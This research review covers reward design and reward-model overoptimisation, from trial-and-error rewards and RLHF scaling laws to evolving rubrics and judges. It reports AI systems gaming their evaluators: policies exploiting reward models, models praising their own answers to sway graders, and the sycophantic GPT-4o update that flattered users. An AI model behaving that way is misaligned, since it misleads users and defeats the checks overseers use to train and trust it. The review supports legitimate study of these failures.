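Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people patch rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in the field an hour to design a reward for a version of Singh and colleagues' world of food and water. A reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task, meaning that an agent optimising it perfectly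 would do the wrong thing in at least some layouts.

The most common cause was scoring each state by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 to the best state, being fed and watered; −1 to the worst, being hungry and thirsty; and 0.3 to a fairly good one, being hungry but not thirsty. Reinforcement learning adds up these scores over time, so an agent that stands at the water and drinks for all 200 steps collects about 60 points without ever eating, and this is the best policy under that reward. An engineer who patches the feed by asking how bad each complaint is could make the same mistake.

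Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess had overfitted their rewards. By this they mean that an earlier reward the participant had tried did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms, while the submitted one scored 1,031. This is a harsh test, because participants had chosen their own algorithm and could win a bonus for doing well with it, so they had little reason to care about the others. A separate experiment with 5,196 rewards is more convincing. Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, changing nothing else, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.07. A proxy revised for one optimiser may therefore need testing again when the optimiser changes. The evidence comes from one toy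 world, though, and many of the experts were students.

### Revising without starting over

One reply to the objection is to keep a probability distribution over possible purposes. When a patched proxy replaces the old one, it can lose what the old one got right. Under inverse reward design, a new failure changes the probabilities, but the old evidence still counts. The system can be cautious or ask where the remaining candidates disagree. This makes the next exploit less dangerous only if the candidates disagree about it. If they all wrongly rate a behaviour highly, the system will pursue it confidently.

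The other reply is to test each revision on old and new cases before adopting it. Old cases can be quick to test. CARD, one of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeps recordings of earlier successes and failures, and checks that a new reward ranks the successes higher before training with it. For the feed, this would mean scoring last year's articles with the new formula and comparing the scores with what readers said about them. CARD didn't consistently outperform the other methods, perhaps because old recordings can't contain behaviour that only the new reward will lead to.

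New cases have to come from running the optimiser on the revised proxy, preferably in the situations most likely to break it. In Booth and colleagues' study, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners, so testing both layouts would have caught at least 11 bad rewards. When Xu and colleagues judged each candidate program from a single starting position instead of many, the search used about half as much computing, but success fell from 86.5% to 68.4%.

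## Does retraining the reward model during training work?

As a language model trains, it keeps producing new outputs that people can judge, and engineers can use those judgements to test the proxy. Retraining the reward model on them usually delays and reduces overoptimisation. In the closest study of the practice, some overoptimisation remained after four rounds.

### How human feedback becomes a reward

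In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two responses, $y_0$ and $y_1$, to the same prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. Engineers then train a reward model $R$ to predict thousands of these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers $y_0$:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big)}.$$

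Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to earn high scores, minus a charge for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, measured in units called nats, and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

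### The overoptimisation curve

Most researchers can't afford enough human ratings to measure overoptimisation precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. These 2022 systems were far weaker than current ones, but the resulting curves are still the standard picture of the problem.

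The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and his co-authors plotted both against the distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the starting policy, whose average gold score they set to zero. They used two optimisers: reinforcement learning, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold scores fitted

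$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much optimisation helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that help declines. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty per nat.) The gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-$n$ formula came from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and also predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

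Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so in these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

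### Why fresh labels help

A reward model trains on responses from the starting policy but then has to score responses from a policy that training has changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accuracy on the first set of responses does not guarantee accuracy on the second. If the reward model overrates a few odd responses, such as repetitive or stylistically exaggerated ones, optimisation makes them common. A fault too rare to matter in the training data can then dominate the output. This is extremal Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues expect it to account for most of the $\beta$ term.

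The remedy is to have the current policy write the new pairs of responses. Raters then see the odd responses and mark them down, and the retrained reward model learns from those ratings. Bai and colleagues introduced this iterated form of RLHF in 2022 because their reward models were unreliable among high-scoring responses, where training data was scarce.

Gao and his co-authors also calculated how much this should help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is

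$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k .$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. At the distance where a single reward model would peak, it multiplies the gold score by $1+\log k$, which is 1.7 for two rounds, 2.1 for three and 2.4 for four. Each additional round adds less than the one before. The formula can't hold for very many short rounds, since the score would grow without limit. Retraining also doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, so it doesn't reduce the losses from selecting on noise.

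### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the full cycle of retraining the reward model and the policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in a second set of runs. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model picked the better of each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these choices and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Each arrangement went through four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds. The KL penalty was 0.0001 per nat, so a policy 200 nats from its start lost only 0.02 points on average, which did almost nothing to prevent overoptimisation.

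In the first round, the judge's score collapsed to below zero beyond a distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, runs that restarted from the original policy stayed above zero at that distance, however they reused the preference data. The gap between the proxy and judge scores had also narrowed, so retraining worked, but how well it worked depended on what each round kept from earlier ones.

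The biggest improvement came from pooling the preference data from every round. Training on the latest round alone did worse, and so did training on a sample from all rounds that kept the total at 1,000. Quantity explains part of this, because the pooled set held 4,000 comparisons by round four. Freshness seems to matter too, because a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first round's with no more data, though that result comes from four seeds instead of eight. The study also didn't include a run with 4,000 comparisons drawn entirely from the original policy, which would have shown how much of the pooled result came from freshness.

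Pooling means retraining on a growing dataset, so Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing the old reward models. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' internal weights. With the smaller reward models, averaging scores or weights was no better overall than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling by the fourth round, but this required running every old model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a different way to reduce computation, which is to update only a small component of the reward model each round, using information from the policy's internal states.

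Recovery depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting every round from the original policy was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round's result kept the faults they had learned. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average score from the judge didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long optimisation narrowing the range of a policy's responses so much that a better reward model has few distinct responses to score. They also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies. Results improved steadily on average, but the most badly overoptimised runs never recovered.

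This complicates the prediction from 2022. The formula adds up distances across rounds, so it assumes that each round continues from the last, and that arrangement did worst here. A restarted policy must cover the whole distance under a single reward model, and it benefits from the earlier rounds only because that reward model is better. Restarting also discards anything useful the earlier policies learned, which limits how far the policy can improve. When revising a proxy, it helps to keep a copy of the policy from before the faulty proxy was in use.

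Gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setup. Average scores did not show all of it. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and judge scores, they found that the two diverged again in every round once the policy had changed enough.

It isn't clear that more rounds would close the gap. The paper's appendix borrows a definition from the theory of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model with parameters $\phi^*$ is stable if

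$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D(\phi^*)}\,\ell(x,y;\phi),$$

where $\mathcal D(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of prompts and responses that results from optimising a policy against that reward model, and $\ell$ is the prediction error. In other words, retraining after a full round of optimisation would give back the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges quickly to such a point under three conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. Reinforcement learning generally violates it, since a slight change in reward can tip a policy into quite different behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on revising at intervals needed a similar limit on how far the optimiser moves between looks.

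The simulated judge makes the problem easier than human judges would, because it doesn't tire and applies the same standard in round four as in round one. Its verdicts also count as correct by definition, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The policy is also small, and stronger models may learn to get high scores in ways that a 410-million-parameter model can't. Wolf and colleagues justify the size by citing the 2022 finding that larger policies overoptimise no more than smaller ones, but that finding came from only two sizes, the larger with 6 billion parameters.

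### Evaluators that change within a single run

Since 2025, researchers have shortened the rounds drastically and begun changing the evaluator within a training run, sometimes at every step. Many of these systems use a rubric, a list of criteria $c_k$ with weights $w_k$. A second language model checks each criterion, and the score is the weight earned divided by the most a response could earn:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{judge}(c_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k}.$$

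A fixed rubric can stop working in two ways. The policy may come to satisfy every criterion, so that all its responses score the same and it has nothing left to learn from. Or it may learn to exploit the grader in a way that someone writing the rubric beforehand would probably not think to forbid. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) mentions models that learned to praise their own answers, for instance by announcing that the advice to follow was highly relevant, which often convinced the grader.

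The OnlineRubrics system compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier one. A language model looks for differences that the human-written rubric ignores and turns them into extra criteria. Its developers prove that the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria still missing from the rubric. Adding correct criteria therefore tightens the bound, but the proof doesn't cover adding incorrect ones.

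In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports with citations. During training, a language model adds criteria to the scoring rubrics. Some reward relevant facts that the model being trained finds in its searches, and others penalize tricks such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. When Shao and colleagues used only the initial rubrics, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

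*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy. The model earns reward for rubrics that distinguish between the policy's responses, cover different qualities and resemble a set of rubrics written in advance. It also earns reward if the policy can use its rubric to improve a response, as judged by those prewritten rubrics.

A reward model can also be updated during training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this on mathematics problems with known answers, using a rule-based checker that compares final answers. Of the answers the checker accepts, 96% are correct, but it rejects 37% of correct answers, often because of unusual formatting. Cooper therefore uses the checker only to find correct solutions. A language model then turns each one into a wrong solution, and the reward model learns to score the original higher. Cooper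 updates the reward model this way at every training step, right after updating the policy.

The table compares each method with a fixed evaluator of the same kind.

| Method and test | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics, win rate on general instructions | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| OnlineRubrics, same test corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
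| EvoRubrics, 4-billion-parameter model, hard medical questions | 23.8 | 27.8 | 36.6 |
| EvoRubrics, 8-billion-parameter model, same questions | 34.3 | 38.3 | 42.3 |
| Cooper, Llama model, five mathematics tests | 38.5 | 24.8 | 42.7 |
| Cooper, Qwen model, same tests | 54.9 | 29.2 | 58.0 |

(Hong and colleagues print the fixed evaluator's average for the Qwen model as 38.9, but the five scores they list average 29.2.)

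Much of the gain from OnlineRubrics looks like a preference for longer answers. Correcting for length shrinks that gain from 8.6 points to 2.4 and eliminates the fixed rubric's gain. OnlineRubrics scored 2.2 points higher than the fixed rubric on held-out general questions and 2.3 points higher on held-out expert ones, both graded by human-written criteria that never changed. Together with the 2-point gain in *DR Tulu*, this suggests a real but modest benefit.

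Cooper's large lead has a different cause, because the fixed reward model it was compared with failed outright. About 120 steps into training, the policy's rewards rose sharply to nearly the maximum while its accuracy on mathematics problems collapsed. Retraining prevented this, but it added little to the rule-based checker that supplied the reward model's labels. When Hong and colleagues trained policies directly on that checker, with no reward model, the results were only half a point below Cooper's.

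Cooper also shows that a standard accuracy test can miss whether a reward model is exploitable. The fixed reward model judged 89.4% of answers correctly on a benchmark, and the retrained one stayed at around 89.7% throughout training. Yet the policy trained against the fixed model learned to exploit it, while the policy trained against the retrained model didn't.

The gains Ding and colleagues report in *EvoRubrics* are the largest for rubrics but the least certain. Each result comes from a single run, and the same language model acted as judge in training and in testing. A rubric writer that they left untrained also beat the fixed rubrics, so some of the improvement came from using a different source of rubrics, not from changing them as the policy improved. They also compared their method with OnlineRubrics, which had helped in another laboratory. With their smaller model, OnlineRubrics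 scored 8.0, far below the fixed rubric's 27.8, and with the larger one it roughly matched the fixed rubric.

### A changed evaluator may not be a corrected one

Fresh human labels can contradict a reward model. Many of the rubric methods have no equivalent check, because they change the rubric when it stops distinguishing between responses, whether or not its scores match human judgment. A criterion that counted headings might distinguish between responses very well without measuring their quality. *DR Tulu* drops added criteria on which every response scores equally and keeps those with the most varied scores. This doesn't protect against such a criterion, although the initial rubrics stay in place for the whole run.

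Ding and colleagues removed the anchor, a set of rubrics written in advance, from the smaller model's training, leaving the rubric writer to judge its own usefulness. The policy still scored 34.0 on the hard medical questions, compared with 27.8 for the fixed rubric. On a second medical benchmark, its score fell from 45.7 before reinforcement learning to 41.7, whereas the anchored version reached 60.5. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks of updating rubric and policy together, and this result looks like a mild case.

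When a task has a right answer, that answer can help keep the revised reward tied to the human purpose. The rubrics in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) score a model's reasoning, and as they evolved, their scores more closely tracked whether the model's final answer was correct. They also became harder to satisfy, while rubrics that did not evolve became steadily easier to satisfy.

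Two papers from October 2026 make the changes more selective. *RARE* (2026) replaces only saturated criteria, meaning those that no longer pick up the remaining differences in quality, and keeps the other criteria and the scoring scale. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses the scores and the variety of responses to determine when to switch from training the policy to training the rubric writer. On two benchmarks, its rubrics distinguished good responses from bad better than those of systems that alternate on a fixed schedule, and they took fewer training steps. But a criterion can saturate either because the policy has become good or because it has learned to satisfy the criterion without improving. The scores look the same in both cases, so telling them apart still requires an outside check.

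### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had several checks in place, but the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

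OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the causes.

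The checks before launch gave mixed evidence:

- Automated tests of capability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided whether to launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

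OpenAI launched the model because the user trial went well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor outside check because it relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of responses and usage patterns, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The only warning sign listed was the testers' subjective unease, which OpenAI gave less weight than the trial. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy all along, so the purpose was already in writing.

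The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Like the restarts in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the rollback returned to a policy from before the fault instead of using more training to remove it.

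OpenAI then announced changes to both the proxy and the checks. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, much as YouTube had done when it moved from clicks to surveys. It also promised to adjust its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. The second account, published on May 2, dealt mainly with evaluation. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Both posts appeared within days of the rollback, too early to show whether the new checks would catch the next problem.

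## What have autonomous research systems done when their metric failed?

When GPT-4o turned sycophantic, people at OpenAI read the complaints, decided what had gone wrong and changed the reward. Several research systems now leave much of that work to AI agents. The agents run experiments for days or weeks, and when a score stops being useful, they can change what the next experiments aim for. People still provide something the agents can't alter, such as a written goal or human-graded examples.

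### A development score that stopped tracking the leaderboard

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had AI agents run a language model's post-training, the later stage of training that improves a general model at particular kinds of task. The agents worked for four rounds over several weeks without human involvement. They competed in the NVIDIA Nemotron-Reasoning Challenge, where everyone starts from the same model and tries to make it better at logic puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the model has to work out a hidden rule, such as one that transforms strings of bits or algebraic equations. The agents could measure progress with an internal development score or the competition's public leaderboard.

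People wrote and audited the base training stack, which consists of the starting model and the code for preparing data, training and evaluation. Every experiment starts from a fresh copy of this stack, even after an earlier experiment has found something better. Each round has eight worker agents. One reruns the baseline so that the others can see how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each try a different kind of change. The workers carry no memory from one round to the next. An earlier version had specialised agents that passed unfinished work to one another, as a human team might, but accidental variation built up along with the intended changes and nobody could tell which had helped. (Wolf and colleagues' safest runs also went back to the original policy every round.)

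After each round, a collector agent reports the workers' results and leaderboard scores to a supervising agent, which then rewrites the search policy, the instructions for the next round. The policy covers which settings to start from, which kinds of change to try and how large an improvement must be to count. It also includes a growing list of dead ends headed "Don't waste budget on". The supervising agent works under a "constitution" that it can read but not edit. Under these rules, the leaderboard is authoritative, and the agent must use the gap between the two scores as a calibration signal and try a different kind of change if the leaderboard score stalls for two rounds.

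| Round | Main activity | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-written baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Improving basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining improvements, measuring noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the development score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Rebalancing the kinds of puzzle | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores stayed within 0.01 of each other through round 2. In round 3, the workers focused on the equation puzzles, where the development score had long been stuck at about 0.65. They raised it to as much as 0.82 by adding synthetic training data, and the overall development score reached a record 0.93 to 0.94. The same candidates scored only 0.84 to 0.85 on the leaderboard, about the same as before.

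In a second probe, the agents did the opposite and gave equation puzzles less weight in training. The development score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse. The equation score could apparently rise or fall a lot without affecting the leaderboard score. Together, the two probes are better evidence of this than the failed improvement alone, which might have come from one badly made batch of synthetic data.

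The supervising agent then switched from asking for higher development scores to asking for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score, such as reducing the share of over-represented puzzles. Workers also began using a reweighted score to choose among saved versions of the model, and treated any gain on the raw score as suspect until an external test confirmed it. In round 4, the development score fell by 0.04 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86. That ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, when the top entry scored 0.87.

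Shi and colleagues describe this as a discovery in which the system "changed what counted as evidence". That seems too generous, because the constitution had ranked the leaderboard above the development score from the start and told the agent to watch the gap. The agent worked out for itself only which kind of puzzle caused the gap and what to try instead, though this is still useful work.

It is also unclear how much the new policy helped. The leaderboard score rose by 0.01 in round 4, but it had also risen by 0.01 in round 3 under the old policy, and the published scores are given only to the nearest 0.01. Nobody ran a fourth round under the old policy for comparison. The result comes from one campaign with one model and one competition, and nobody has repeated it. Shi and colleagues have also run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but they have no human results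 at that scale to compare with.

The leaderboard is itself a proxy, since NVIDIA presumably wants models that reason well, not only models that solve these puzzles. The agents consulted it every round to choose their next experiments, which made it somewhat less reliable as an outside check. With eight candidates a round, the effect is probably slight, but the system still selected for leaderboard score, so the result might be lower than 0.86 on a fresh set of puzzles.

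### Adding what the first objectives left out

A chemist designing an antibiotic has no leaderboard to consult after every round. Du and colleagues built SAGA for problems like this, where the optimiser can only work with computed predictions and the real test is slow. Scientists write down a goal, which stays the same, and four modules then take turns:

1. The planner turns the goal into objectives that a computer can score, and can give each a weight.
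2. The implementer looks up existing methods, writes a scoring program for each new objective and tests it. If it finds no reliable way to compute the objective, it sends the planner back to think again.
3. The optimiser searches for designs with high scores.
4. The analyser tracks the scores, inspects individual designs and writes a report for the planner. It can also end the search if the designs already meet the goal.

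In the antibiotic task, the first objectives included high predicted activity against the bacterium *E. coli* and low predicted toxicity. In autopilot mode, with no human help, the analyser reported that the molecules became less like usable drugs as their predicted activity rose. It also found that the top molecules relied heavily on chemical groups the body tends to break down, such as phenols. The planner then added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness, and the next molecules improved on both. Experts later checked the stability score and found it correct.

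Human involvement changed which problems the system dealt with first. In co-pilot mode, where scientists work with both the planner and the analyser, their comments led the system to fix molecules that would have been hard to make. In semi-pilot mode, where they comment only on the analysis, the system put off strict chemical constraints and gave more weight to antibacterial activity in the early rounds. On the computed scores, all three modes balanced activity and drug-likeness better than the version with frozen objectives, which overoptimised predicted activity.

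That comparison probably makes revision look slightly better than it is, because drug-likeness was one of the five scores Du and colleagues used to judge the molecules, and the full system had added a drug-likeness filter to its objectives, which the frozen version couldn't do. REINVENT4, a separate program for designing molecules, also did better when given SAGA's objectives, which is more encouraging. Booth and colleagues found that people often tailor a reward to one learning algorithm, but these objectives at least worked with two optimisers.

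Frozen objectives failed in similar ways on other tasks. When the task was to design magnets without rare-earth elements, the frozen version raised magnetisation and lowered supply risk, but its materials were not stable enough. In chemical engineering, a program rewarded only for purity added equipment that did nothing to separate the liquids. SAGA added cost and complexity to the objectives, which produced simpler plants with purity still close to ideal. It can also cap a score once a design is good enough, so that the optimiser gains nothing by sacrificing other objectives to raise it further. In one run, SAGA replaced the original measure of supply risk, an index of market concentration, with one that penalised rare-earth elements directly.

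#### What the laboratory confirmed

Chemists made SAGA's top 28 antibiotic candidates. Four of them reduced the growth of *E. coli* by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre, but only alongside an agent that makes the bacterium's outer membrane more permeable. The researchers then tested each of the four on two human cell lines, at the lowest concentration that inhibited the bacteria. Only compound 8 showed little toxicity in both, although low predicted toxicity had been an objective from the beginning. The most potent of the four worked at 16 micrograms per millilitre, while compound 8 needed 128.

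Compound 8 is chemically unlike known antibiotics. Du and colleagues present it as a starting point that still needs to be made more potent and better at entering bacteria. The laboratory confirmed one promising lead, which is the goal of this stage of drug discovery.

In a second task, SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Three of the 24 nanobodies that the researchers tested attached to it. SAGA's final scoring formula gave these three higher scores than the 21 failures ($p = 0.03$), while no single standard measurement separated the two groups at the usual 5% level.

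This tests a revised proxy more directly than counting successful designs does, because it compares the score itself with laboratory results. But there were only three binders, and the score's predictions were compared with those of single measurements. The search had started from a weighted combination of such measurements, so it would be more informative to test whether the final combination predicted binding better than the first one.

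The laboratory results cover only designs from the full system, with none from the frozen version for comparison. They show that SAGA can find real leads, but not that revising the objectives helped it do so. The results also came after the search and did not change any objective. Du and colleagues list laboratory feedback as a future extension. In autopilot mode, the only check on the proxy is an AI analyser's review of computed properties.

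In the other three fields the evidence is entirely computational. Prediction models that SAGA had not optimised against rated its DNA sequences as strongly specific to liver cells. Physics calculations supported its designs for magnets and superhard materials, and simulations supported its designs for chemical plants. Using separate predictors is a sensible precaution, but the predicted toxicity of the antibiotics shows that such scores can differ greatly from laboratory results.

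### Judges that evolve with the agents

Other systems use an AI judge that changes over time. This matters most for work such as writing a paper, which no test suite can score. *who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fixed judge, like a fixed rubric, eventually stops telling good candidates apart, and the search stalls. But if the judge can change freely, a higher score no longer means that anything has improved.

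Their solution is a system in which Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let judges improve under a fixed test of their own. The system keeps a growing family tree of programs. Each program contains agents that do the work, agents that judge it and an agent that edits all of this code, including its own. The search runs in stretches called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen judge scores all the work.
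2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival judges and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For papers, the answers are past decisions to accept or reject. For mathematical proofs, they are human grades.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the judge only if it does better on the anchor. A tie keeps the old judge.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, and the new judge rescores old work as the search returns to it.

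The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. If a judge $e$ has been right $S_e$ times on the anchor and wrong $F_e$ times, its score is

$$b(e)=\text{the 5th percentile of }\mathrm{Beta}(1+S_e,\;1+F_e),$$

where the Beta distribution describes how accurate the judge might plausibly be, given that record. A judge that gets 8 of 10 examples right scores about 0.53, and one that gets 75 of 100 right scores about 0.67. The second wins despite its lower success rate, because the first might just have been lucky. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the judge's true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can lower that accuracy by at most $2\eta$.

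Step 4 turned out to be necessary. When Iacob and colleagues replaced the judge but kept the old scores, the ranking of candidates hardly changed (its correlation with the old ranking stayed at 0.90 or above), so the new judge had little influence. Rescoring also takes the most compute. The system doubles the interval between checkpoints, which keeps total rescoring below twice the number of evaluations. Checking after every evaluation would make the total grow with the square of that number.

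The comparison system searches the same way but keeps its evaluator fixed. The table gives each system's best results, except that for paper reviewers it gives the most accurate ones.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | Held-out tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, shorter programming tasks | Held-out tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
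| Writing papers | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing proofs | Average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Reviewing papers | Agreement with human decisions | 88% | 84% |

The DeepSWE result is 23 tasks against 21, from one run of each system on 28 held-out tasks. It is also hard to credit the judges for the difference, because every judge before the last approved more than 80% of the patches that failed the software's tests, which gave the search almost no information, and the winning program had already appeared before the last judge took over. On Polyglot the difference is three tasks out of 166, although the evolving system used 26% to 42% fewer tokens.

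The largest improvement is in writing papers. One of the four AI reviewers had evolved alongside the writer, but without that reviewer the acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%. The best writer took about five times as much search as the fixed system's, but another reached 38.8% with roughly the same amount. No human experts judged the papers, so the writer may have learned what AI reviewers rate highly. For proofs, the average grade has a standard error of about 0.4, and without the system's own grader the score is 4.03 against 3.60. A hand-built proof-writing program scores 4.08 with the same two graders.

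Iacob and colleagues also ran their own system without replacing the evaluator, which isolates the effect of revision better. With one fixed reviewer, all 75 of the writer's validation papers were eventually accepted, so the reviewer's verdicts no longer distinguished good papers from better ones. For proofs, they compared the resulting graders with human grades on 548 held-out examples. The full system's grader agreed with the humans 67.3% of the time, while two versions that never replaced the evaluator reached 56.0% and 65.7%. Those two versions differ by 9.7 points, and the full system leads the better one by only 1.6, so the benefit of replacing the grader could be anywhere from substantial to negligible.

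#### Correcting a bias that the anchor doesn't contain

The paper reviewer from the fixed system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. An anchor made of human papers can't reveal this. After each replacement, Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

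$$\tfrac12 p_+ + \tfrac14 p_- + \tfrac14 r,$$

where $p_+$ is the share of good human papers it accepts, $p_-$ the share of bad ones it rejects, and $r$ the share of the collected AI papers it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores one half, the same as one that accepts everything, so indiscriminate harshness doesn't pay.

The search then settled on a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. Its agreement with human decisions fell to 80%. Equal acceptance rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody had checked. The training signal treated every collected AI paper as deserving rejection. The revision was based on a reasonable suspicion that a panel of human readers could have tested.

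Another experiment changed the practice tasks instead of the judge. Agents wrote rewards to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the system added tasks with progressively larger obstacles. Scoring on those tasks gave less weight to speed and more to holding a steady heading. The researchers then asked the agents to write rewards for jumping. The robot learned to jump in all five runs with obstacles and in three of the five without. This result is better replicated than the others, but people had fixed the obstacle schedule in advance, so the robot's performance could not change it.

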